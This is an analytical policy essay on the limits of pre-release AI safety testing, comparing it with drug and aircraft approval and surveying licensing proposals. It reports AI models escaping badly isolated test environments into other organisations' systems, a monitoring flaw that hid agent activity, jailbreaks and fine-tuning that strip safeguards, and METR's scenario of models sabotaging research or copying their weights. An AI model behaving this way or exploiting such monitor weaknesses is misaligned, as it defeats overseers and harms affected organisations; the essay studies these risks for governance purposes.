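Outsiders tested GPT-4 and o1 before their developer had finished them, so the versions tested differed from the versions sold. Companies now also create such differences on purpose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms. Fable is for general use and has safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos allows more of those tasks and goes only to vetted customers. Anthropic assessed the overall level of risk on Mythos, which most people can't use.

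Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as an agent without the extra safeguards the company adds to its products. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Customers use the model with those safeguards, so it probably refuses such requests more often in practice than it did in the tests.

Testing Mythos, the less restricted version, is the cautious way to measure ability. If Mythos can't design a new biological weapon, adding a filter won't give it that ability. But the test doesn't measure how well the filter on Fable, the public version, works. That requires a separate test on Fable, and Anthropic reports that it found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

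Changes after release are harder to test for. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an essay from the Centre for Future Generations, notes that researchers have overcome a model's safeguards by training it further on a few harmful examples, for as little as $200. It adds that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both found that supporting software could give models dangerous new abilities, including hacking and manipulation. A government can test the original model thoroughly and still know little about what people later make from it. The essay also warns that some future agents may keep learning while people use them, which would leave no finished version to test.

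The usual reply is that testers should repeat their work after any significant change, as UK AISI has suggested. This is sensible, but somebody has to tell the testers about the change and decide whether it is significant. Retesting also multiplies the work of testers, who often get only days with each new model.

### Ten thousand failures a day

Even if a model safely handles all 3,000 requests that testers send it, its failure rate could still be surprisingly high.

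If a model fails on a proportion p of requests, its chance of getting through n independent requests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, which falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. So after n requests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, or 0.1% for 3,000 requests.

If customers send the model 10 million comparable requests a day, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 failures daily. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't rule out any rate below 0.1%.

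| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Daily failures still possible at 10 million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

Real tests are usually near the top of this table. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical test sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use handle billions a day.

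*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives a formula for the chance that a test misses a rare fault that users later encounter: (1 − ε)ᵐ × [1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ], where ε is the share of cases with the fault, m is the number of trials in the test and N is the number of requests after release. A test of 3,000 requests has about a 97% chance of missing a fault that occurs once in 100,000 requests, so a perfect result is almost as likely with the fault as without it. With 10 million requests a day, users would encounter that fault about 100 times daily.

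The bound also depends on the tests being independent. If testers write 30 scenarios and run each one 100 times, they have 3,000 results but have tried only 30 situations. For a fault that appears only in certain situations, such as when a patient's notes contain an unusual drug name, the bound is nearer to 3/30, or 10%.

How much this matters depends on the failure. Ten thousand clumsy sentences a day would do little harm across millions of users, but the same number of wrong drug doses could hurt many people. Even a single failure may be unacceptable if it gives someone instructions that would let them build a biological weapon.

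Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, offer the best available reply to the problem of scale. Their method gets more information from each test query by estimating how often it would produce a harmful answer if someone sent it many times, rather than recording only whether one answer was safe. A query that gets 999 refusals and one harmful answer would pass most single trials, but such near misses indicate how bad the worst queries in a larger set may be.

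They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores in the test. Statistical theory suggests that, among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should fall in roughly a straight line as the score rises. They fit that line and extend it to estimate the score of the riskiest query in a much larger set.

Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% came within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across a wider range of settings, 72% of forecasts of the riskiest query came that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, which suggests that some of the other forecasts were off by much more. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates matter most because they give a developer false confidence.

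The method improves on counting failures, but Jones and colleagues report successful forecasts only for increases of up to a thousandfold in the number of queries. Going from 3,000 test requests to 10 million on a popular product's first day is an increase of more than three thousandfold. The forecasts also assume that people will send the same mix of requests after release as the testers did. A trial with real users helps with this, but people's requests change over time.

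### When someone is looking for the failure

The 0.1% bound applies only to requests like those in the test. An attacker chooses the requests most likely to make the model fail, so the bound is too low for deliberate attacks.

Suppose one wording in a million gets past a model's safeguards. Ordinary users would rarely use it, but an attacker who finds it can reuse it and post it online for others to copy. For those people, the failure rate may be close to 100%, even though the average rate the testers measured was accurate.

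Repeated attempts also help an attacker. If each independent attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, a program has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts and a 95% chance in 3,000. An attacker who keeps trying can therefore still exploit a failure that is rare enough to be missed in a test of 3,000 requests.

Jones and colleagues limit their misuse forecasts to attackers who don't adapt. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they had an AI model write 100,000 independent queries, but a human attacker would read the refusals and change tactics.

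Red teaming is the better method here because the testers also adapt. But when red teamers find nothing, nobody can calculate a failure rate from that result, because the attacks they tried aren't a random sample of all possible attacks. They can report only how long they tried and with what help. Companies can also make repeated attempts harder by banning accounts that send many suspicious requests, though this is less effective against attackers who can open new accounts.

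### Danger before release

In January 2025 METR, whose tests of GPT-4 had helped establish pre-release testing, argued that companies and evaluators were wrong to rely on testing at that stage. It criticized its own past work for the same reason.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that a powerful AI model can do harm as soon as it exists, so a test before release may come too late. Products such as cars and toys mainly endanger the people who use them, so a crash test before a car is sold comes early enough. METR compares a powerful model to a dangerous pathogen or nuclear technology, for which society requires strong security long before anyone uses it.

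Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the company's safeguards, and a test before release does little about that. METR adds that training is less reversible than release. A company can withdraw a model from sale or forbid its staff to use it, but somebody may steal the weights as long as they exist.

Employees could also misuse a model in secret, for ideological or practical reasons. Or the model itself might act on aims that nobody gave it, during training or while staff use it. METR suggests that such a model might sabotage research, copy its weights off the company's computers, or gain human supporters through persuasion or coercion. Testing the model for danger only after staff have begun to use it is too late to prevent any of this.

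METR also objects to the secrecy. If the company tells nobody that its program can make convincing photographs of events that never happened, people have no reason to be more careful about what they believe.

METR accepted that testing before release can prevent many harms, such as the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction or outsiders using a model for cybercrime. It called this testing probably necessary but "insufficient to ensure safety on its own", and complained that governments and companies had neglected other measures.

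METR wanted companies to test for dangerous abilities earlier, at the latest before large numbers of staff began using a model. It also wanted them to forecast what their next model would be able to do, and not to build it if they couldn't handle the risks. It asked for better protection of the weights and closer monitoring of how staff and AI agents used models inside the company. METR said companies should publish their rules for these decisions and disclose dangerous abilities, though not every detail, and that they should give whistleblowers much stronger protection.

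In an essay, the Centre for Future Generations goes further and calls on governments to decide which systems are too dangerous to develop, and to require safety guarantees before development begins. That would prevent the theft of a forbidden model, because there would be no weights to steal. However, officials would have to judge a model's dangers before anyone could test it, when the evidence is weakest.

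Events since then support METR's worry about models acting harmfully inside companies. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) adds that Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which faulty test environments let its internal models onto the internet, where they gained unauthorised access to the live systems of three organisations. All of these incidents happened during tests of hacking ability, so testing earlier would not have been enough by itself. An early test in a badly isolated environment can cause the same harm.

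Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also supports METR's view that some of the danger lies in a developer's internal use of its models. For the main kinds of unintended model behaviour it considers, the company judges catastrophic harm more likely to come from its own internal use than from customers' use. The report describes a review before internal deployment, which is close to the minimum METR had asked for.

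There is less evidence about theft and misuse by staff. The Centre for Future Generations cites the unintended release of Meta's LLaMA model, but that was not the kind of theft METR feared. The main reasons to guard a model's weights are how much damage a theft could do and how hard it would be to reverse.

British officials have moved towards METR's position. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that risks are "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". The institute plans to help companies improve their technical practices but does not seek to impose requirements. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed weak controls on training, containment and internal use before release among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. A California law, SB 53, already requires frontier developers to send the state regular summaries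 of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

### Testing during training, and evaluators inside the company

In July 2026 Axios reported that some evaluators wanted outside testing to take place during training. Testers might then notice a dangerous ability before the company's staff began to rely on the model. But a model in training keeps changing, so outsiders would have to test it repeatedly, and a reassuring result could be out of date within weeks. Outsiders working remotely would also still see little of how the company guarded and used the model.

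A larger change would be to put evaluators inside the company. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents much as an employee would, usually while working in its offices. Most outside tests so far have used a fixed version of a model through an API. These tests can show whether the model can write malicious code, but not whether anyone would notice the model running that code on the company's own network.

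In Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, an author who helped assemble an earlier evaluation team regrets not having worked inside the leading companies sooner. "What we got wrong was placement," the author writes, adding that the team had neither the money nor the access to do so.

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, so that activity was much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a tester with access only to the model would have been very unlikely to find it.

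In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They couldn't send queries to the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Even investigators working on site depended on what the company let them see. Together, the two pilots are good evidence that embedded evaluators can find things other testers would miss, but the pilots were too short and narrow to show that such evaluators can monitor a whole company.

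The idea gained powerful supporters that autumn. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators continuing access. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its competitors, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later made a similar promise. In November, Amodei included embedded evaluators in an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had begun working with some by then.

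Charnock and colleagues say such an arrangement should cover how the company monitors its internal agents, what it allows them to do, and whether its models behave as intended throughout their development. They want the assessment to be continuous, because a company keeps retraining its models and giving them new tools and permissions. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive details, but not findings that were merely embarrassing. Serious problems that the company left unresolved would go to its board or another oversight body. As the practice matured, they would also go to a government if the other arrangements had failed.

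Companies have some reasonable objections to embedded assessments. Evaluators might overhear trade secrets and later take a job with a competitor. Charnock and colleagues reply that banks face a similar problem, and that certain senior American bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they have supervised. Embedded assessments also take up time for both companies and evaluators. Few organisations can do this work, so at first they may have to move people away from testing models before release.

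The legal risk is harder to remove. An evaluator who finds that a company's monitoring doesn't work as advertised may have to hand over the evidence in a court case. While the assessments remain voluntary, a company can avoid this risk by refusing to take part. Charnock and colleagues mention that a contract could let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish anything. That might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would also let it suppress the worst findings.

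## What difference does it make that the tester cannot block a release?

In Britain and the United States, a developer can release a model even after a government tester has found something alarming. Companies that make drugs or aircraft cannot do this, because a regulator examines their evidence and can keep the product off the market. The power to block a product affects what companies test, and how carefully, long before the regulator uses it. It can also fail to stop an unsafe product, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX.

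### How a drug gets approved

After laboratory and animal studies, a company must ask the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it tries a new drug on people. The FDA has 30 days to review this first request, according to Biotility, a training centre at the University of Florida.

The trials then proceed in phases. Phase I tests for basic toxicity in people without the disease, and Phases II and III test safety and effectiveness in people with it (Carpenter and Ezell, *An FDA for AI?*, 2024). Phase III trials are the largest, and Friends of Cancer Research notes that they often compare the drug with a control. A serious danger found in an early trial can end the process before many people have taken the drug.

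Companies can work with the regulator before a trial on its endpoint, the result that will show whether the drug works. Fixing the endpoint in advance stops a company from searching the data afterwards for something that improved. The outcomes that matter most to patients, such as survival, can take years to measure, so regulators often accept a substitute that changes sooner, such as tumour growth.

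AI test scores, such as the number of hacking challenges a model completes, are also substitutes for the real concern, which is damage in the world. But the link between score and damage is much less clear. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), an expert said it is hard to know what a higher score on a weapons test means for the risk.

After the trials, the company submits all its test data and details of how it will make the drug. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether to accept the application for review. Its doctors, statisticians, chemists and other scientists then examine the data and the proposed label, according to an FDA overview. The company bears the burden of proof, so the FDA can reject a drug for weak evidence without showing that it harms anyone. Government AI testers have to find any dangers themselves, in whatever time the company allows.

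### When silence meant approval

Under a 1906 law, the US government could inspect most drugs and remove them from sale, but companies didn't need its approval before selling them. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat, after checking its flavour, appearance and smell. Nobody had tested whether it was poisonous. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a toxic chemical used in antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes an approval system for AI.

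The next year, Congress required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before they sold it. But the FDA's *1962 Drug Amendments* explains that an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency intervened, so an overworked reviewer could let a drug through by doing nothing. Companies had filed 13,000 applications by 1962, the FDA reports, which works out to more than ten a week.

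The case of thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects, showed how much depended on the reviewer. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept the drug off the American market in the early 1960s by rejecting its application. *Certified Safe* reports that it still caused 17 abnormal births in the United States.

News of Kelsey's decision helped build support for a stronger law, which Congress passed in 1962. Since then, companies have needed the FDA's approval before selling a new drug. According to the FDA, the law also required manufacturers to prove in well-controlled trials that a drug was effective. The agency also had to check whether the drugs it had approved as safe since 1938 worked.

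Proof that a drug works gives the regulator a benefit to weigh against the risks. A cancer drug with severe side effects may be worth approving if it prolongs life, but even a small risk isn't justified if a drug has no benefit.

AI testers in the UK and the US have less legal power than the FDA had in 1938, when it could keep a drug off the market by objecting within 60 days. UK AISI takes no responsibility for release decisions, and section 3(c) of Executive Order 14409 rules out using the US testing framework as a permit system.

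| | Drugs under the 1938 law | Drugs under the 1962 law | Aircraft | Voluntary AI testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to prove what? | The manufacturer, that the drug is safe | The manufacturer, that the drug is safe and works | The manufacturer, that the design meets each requirement | Nobody; testers look for dangers |
| What if the government does nothing? | The drug can go on sale after 60 days | The drug stays off the market | The aircraft can't enter service | The developer can release the model |
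| What if the government objects? | The drug stays off the market | The drug stays off the market | The aircraft can't enter service | The developer decides what to do |

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs, which it calls types. *Certified Safe* models its AI proposal on this process. The regulator sets the requirements, and the company plans tests to show that it meets each one. The regulator approves the product only when the results satisfy every requirement.

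The process has a very good record. *Certified Safe* counts only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024, although airlines operated more than ten million flights a year. But the count excludes the two 737 MAX crashes because the aircraft belonged to Indonesian and Ethiopian airlines.

The FAA certified the first 737 MAX on 8 March 2017 by amending an existing certificate. The MAX was the twelfth model derived from the original 737, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off the following March, killing 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

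Both crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing had not classified MCAS as critical to safety. Good Morning America quotes the committee's finding that this kept important information from pilots, and that Boeing had played down the software's novelty to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training. Boeing also assumed pilots would respond faster than anyone had demonstrated, according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*.

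The FAA had delegated some of its checks to Boeing's own employees. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that the FAA also sometimes overruled its own technical experts. The FAA's head, Stephen Dickson, told the committee that the certification system was not broken, but conceded that it could improve. The committee's chair, Peter DeFazio, was astonished that Boeing and the FAA both still considered the certification compliant, and said the problem was that "it was compliant and people died."

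The FAA had full legal power to refuse the certificate, but it failed to use that power because it relied too much on the company for information and checks. A veto over AI models could fail in the same way. Government AI testers are better placed than the FAA was in one respect, since they run their own tests with their own staff. But if they had to approve every release, they might soon have to delegate much of the work to the developers. A developer could also reduce scrutiny of a new model by presenting it as a minor update of one that had already passed.

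### What the power to refuse changes

Carpenter and Ezell use the term "approval regulation" for a system that combines compulsory tests with a veto. They argue that the two powers reinforce each other. A drug company needs particular results to get approval, so the FDA can set rules for the tests that produce them. The FDA also sees the trials and their results on roughly the same schedule as the company, whereas outside AI testers see only what the company chooses to show them.

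The veto also gives companies a reason to produce better evidence. The regulator probably demands more than a company would gather for itself, so the company runs more tests. Drug companies also want the regulator to trust them, because they make more money from new products than old ones and so keep returning to it. AI developers would be in a similar position, since they release new models every few months.

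The threat of a fine gives a large company a weaker reason to comply than the threat of a blocked release. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) observes that wealthy technology companies often budget for regulatory fines each year, whereas a drug company that fails to win approval cannot sell the drug.

Drug companies' behavior after approval gives a rough idea of how much the veto matters. The FDA often asks for further studies once a drug is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of 85 such commitments for drugs approved in 2008, which found that companies had fulfilled only 26 of them five years later. Some of the studies may have needed more time, but the figure is consistent with the idea that companies produce evidence most reliably when a sale depends on it.

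The same pressure can lead companies to hide bad evidence. Boeing had a reason to play down MCAS because closer scrutiny could have meant more pilot training. The Ada Lovelace Institute gives the example of Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million vehicles with software that cheated on emissions tests. OpenAI and Anthropic have let government testers examine unreleased safeguards, but they might have been less open if the testers could have blocked a release. A law could compel companies to hand over evidence, but officials would have to know what to ask for.

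### The argument that testing needs a veto

The Ada Lovelace Institute argued in May 2024 that testing AI models means little unless somebody can stop them from going on sale. It compared Britain's arrangement to testing drugs by standards that a pharmaceutical company alone had set, with no regulator able to deny approval. It wanted UK AISI and sector regulators to be able to demand models, training data and documents, block releases, and remove unsafe products from the market.

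This would be expensive. The institute noted that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, well above UK AISI's current £66 million. It suggested fees or levies on industry might have to cover the cost, as they do in pharmaceuticals and finance.

The institute's fuller report that July drew on interviews with 16 experts from AI companies, evaluation firms, universities and civil society. They said companies had responded to bad results, or might respond, by changing the model's training, adding safeguards, delaying the release or limiting who could use the model. But the institute found worrying results rarely slowed a company down much. One interviewee said some companies avoided evaluations so that nobody could hold them accountable for a flaw. Another said many companies ran tests without first deciding what result would be unacceptable, which left executives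 to decide afterwards. Some interviewees called evaluations "pointless" without enforcement.

Sixteen interviews are too few to show how often companies ignore bad results, and these took place in early 2024, when government testing had barely begun. But the interviewee who complained about tests without a clear goal identified a real weakness. A drug company and its regulator can agree before a trial what counts as success, whereas nobody has to agree what counts as failure in a voluntary AI test, so a company can always find a reason to release the model.

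The same report reveals a problem with the institute's argument. It ranked three uses of evaluations from most to least practical at the time: exploring unfamiliar risks, investigating a particular concern, and deciding whether to license a model. It warned that a poor test might flag a harmless model or pass a dangerous one.

So the institute thinks testing must be backed by the power to block a release, but also that current tests are a weak basis for using that power. It believes more investment and more rigorous tests could solve this. Until then, a regulator with that power would sometimes have to block or approve a model on poor evidence.

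The institute still compares AI with older industries. MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025) reports that the institute urged ministers to bring AI into line with aviation and pharmaceuticals. It wanted their planned bill to settle who decides what "safe" means and when regulators could intervene.

### Can advice, publicity or lawsuits do the job?

Testing can make a difference even when the tester cannot block a release. UK AISI had no power over OpenAI in 2025, but the company retrained its classifiers and fixed weaknesses in its products in response to UK AISI's reports. Advice works well when the company agrees that there is a problem and can fix it without much expense. There is far less evidence that it works when the company would have to give up a profitable release.

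In June 2026, a government issued a binding order against Anthropic instead. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic said the American government, UK AISI and other organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, which led to the export-control order.

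Anthropic responded with a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, according to ICTbusiness' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models*. The American centre tested the old and new safeguards. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

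The order probably produced a faster fix than advice would have, but the evidence that it made the public much safer is weaker. Anthropic said the flaw had not exposed any hacking ability unique to its Mythos models, and that the centre's researchers considered even the old safeguards extraordinarily strong. The company also accepted that the new classifier would block more harmless requests.

Anthropic objected to the way the government had acted and said that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. But it supported a power to block unsafe releases through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

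The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes FDA-style approval for AI but thought the White House's improvised version might be worse. The FDA follows an established process and has to give technical reasons tied to specific risks. Anthropic had no public standard to meet and had to negotiate in private to get its models back. A veto set out in law can protect companies as well as the public, because it limits the reasons officials can use to block a release.

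A tester without legal power may also be able to put pressure on a developer by publishing a bad result, since customers may then go elsewhere. But the tester must be free to publish. Days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, officials reportedly told the American centre to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. The AI Security Institute publishes more but withholds its most sensitive results, so publicity may be least useful for the worst dangers.

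The threat of a lawsuit could also make a developer take a tester's warning seriously, and the Ada Lovelace Institute recommends clear liability rules alongside testing. But a lawsuit normally comes after someone has been harmed, and no company could pay for a catastrophe. Liability can also discourage companies from keeping good records. One of the institute's interviewees said companies were often reluctant to document how they carried out evaluations because they feared legal consequences. Carpenter and Ezell point out that governments can use both approval and liability, as they do with drug companies.

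### How a model differs from a medicine

The FDA approves a drug for a particular use, so it knows roughly who will take the drug and what benefit they should get, and can weigh that benefit against the side effects. A general-purpose model might draft a discharge letter for one person, write a poem for another and help a third break into a computer. Nobody can run a trial that adds up all its benefits and harms. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts much of this objection, so it also wants regulators to test particular products in the settings where people use them.

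This comparison with drugs is inexact, because doctors can prescribe them for purposes the FDA never approved. But doctors are trained to make that decision and can be sued for a bad one. Most people who use an AI model have no such professional deciding whether it suits their purpose.

Carpenter and Ezell raise further difficulties. A drug's molecule stays the same, so researchers can combine the results of thousands of patients who took it. But people can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools, and it isn't obvious when the result becomes a new product that needs a new approval. Drug regulators also know many of the dangers to look for, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often they occur. The worst harms people fear from AI have never happened, so nobody can calculate their probability from past cases. Testers may also fail to imagine the right danger. Before the 2008 financial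 crisis, regulators tested whether institutions could survive a shock, but they did not imagine a severe enough fall in house prices.

A failed drug can also sit on a shelf without much danger, but METR warned that someone could steal an unreleased model, and a veto over releases would not prevent that.

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approving frontier models may not yet exist, though they could develop. Drug approval took most of a century to reach its present form. It relied on advances in pharmacology and statistics, and the FDA's experience led to new scientific methods. Carpenter and Ezell also recognise that learning this way is dangerous with AI, because a government might not recover from the disaster it learns from.

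These objections are strongest against a regulator that decides whether a whole model does more good than harm. They are weaker against a narrow veto, such as one over models that would give a beginner substantial help with a biological weapon. The developer could keep most of the model's benefits by strengthening its safeguards against that use, and the regulator wouldn't have to put a value on discharge letters or poems. In the hospital example, such a veto might prevent the biological danger but would not prevent the wrong dose.

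### What waiting costs

Delaying a good drug can also kill patients who need it. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs reaching the American market by more than half. He concluded that patients had lost more from missing good drugs than they had gained from avoiding useless ones. Other economists blamed part of the fall on a shortage of promising new research.

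A later change in the law provides more direct evidence about delay. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that helped the FDA review applications faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that this faster access was worth 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn as unsafe had caused a loss of no more than about 56,000. The first figure is approximate because they converted economic gains into years of life, but it suggests that the earlier delays had been harmful. The faster reviews still relied on trial evidence, so the estimate doesn't show that the FDA should have approved drugs without trials. Carpenter and Ezell note that most of the cost of approval comes from the trials rather than the agency's decision.

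A delay to an AI model will often do less harm, because customers can keep using the previous one. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Anthropic said that Fable had reached hundreds of millions of people, so the disruption was probably considerable, but there is no good estimate of how much it harmed them.

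Delay matters more when a new model can do something useful that older ones can't, such as finding security flaws in a hospital's software. Each week of delay gives attackers more time to find the same flaws. A developer can reduce this risk by giving the model to selected defenders first, as Executive Order 14409 envisages.

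## Should developers need a licence or government approval?

The stage at which a government can use a veto affects both how much the veto delays useful models and how much danger it prevents. A government could license the company, the training of a particular model, or each release. It could also let developers proceed without prior approval but keep the power to stop them in an emergency. By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed versions of several of these designs, but none had become law.

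### Four designs

A developer licence covers the company. A regulator would examine its security, staff and testing procedures, and could suspend the licence if these became inadequate. The licence could also cover a company's internal use of its models, which a check before release misses. But a well-run company can still build a dangerous model, so the regulator would need to require tests of the models as well.

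If training runs need a licence, a developer must get permission before it starts training a new model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how this could grow out of simpler rules. Companies would first tell the government about a planned run. Later they would have to submit a structured argument that the run was acceptably safe, as nuclear power plant operators do. Eventually they might have to wait for approval, as researchers must before some high-risk biological experiments. Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so Belfield would use a run's computing power to decide whether the rules cover it.

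Approving each release gives the regulator much better evidence, because the model already exists and can be tested. If the results weren't good enough, Belfield's regulator could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. But by then the company's own staff may have been using the model for months.

Under an emergency power, developers don't need permission, and the government has to find the danger and justify acting on it. The American drug law of 1906 worked similarly.

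### How licensing rose and fell

On 16 May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, what rules he would make for AI. Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. He also wanted independent audits and safety standards based on tests for dangerous abilities, such as self-replication.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made a fuller case for the idea that July. It identified three problems: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, it is hard to stop people misusing a model after release, and models can spread quickly through theft or publication. The paper called for safety standards, a duty to register and report, and some means of enforcement, possibly including licences. It described self-regulation as a useful but insufficient first step.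 Some of its authors worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and one author, Jade Leung, soon joined the British taskforce.

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a framework for an AI law that centred on licensing. An independent body would have licensed companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or AI for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. The licence conditions would have included risk management and testing before release.

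Congress did not pass it, and Biden's order the following month only required developers to submit reports. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have forbidden the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. A bill introduced in Congress at the end of that year would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, but it did not become law either. By May 2025, Altman was telling senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI.

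The new administration shared that view. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, it shifted its focus from the risks that had concerned Biden to winning a global race, particularly against China, and began removing rules it considered burdensome. Hawley and Blumenthal kept trying, and their bill of September 2025 would have barred developers from deploying an advanced model unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme, a much weaker condition than requiring them to pass.

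### Permission without a law

The idea returned in 2026, first as a White House practice without a statute. In July, a CNBC report reprinted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) described officials choosing which companies and other organisations could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves, through programmes that gave selected partners early access for cybersecurity. A White House official told CNBC that the administration did not approve releases.

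The administration still opposed licensing in principle. In late September, when the White House announced an executive order and an agreement with industry, Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Two weeks later, Conner called the unpublished testing framework a "de facto" licensing system in Lawfare. By December, the White House's Super Intelligence Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

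So Congress now had an option besides requiring approval or leaving developers free to release models. It could pass a statute that replaced the improvised approvals with published rules and a right of appeal.

### The bills in Congress

Three bills were the most serious candidates in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

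Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It is the only one of the three proposals that would create a full licensing system, in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise the administration's current practice. Schiff's September essay, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), had called for a law requiring AI companies to accept independent monitors inside their organisations.

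The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before staff or customers used them. This partly answers METR's objection that testing before public release comes too late. Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The government could also limit how fast a company's models became more capable and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the government could in effect forbid fully automated AI research.

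The bill's sponsors are two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. They promised "strong government oversight and due process" in Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy argues that companies should be able to show that they have "done their homework" before their systems are widely used.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a first draft of the FRONTIER Act in June. Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) calls that draft the most comprehensive bipartisan AI framework up to that time. The bill they introduced in July shows in detail how an emergency power could work.

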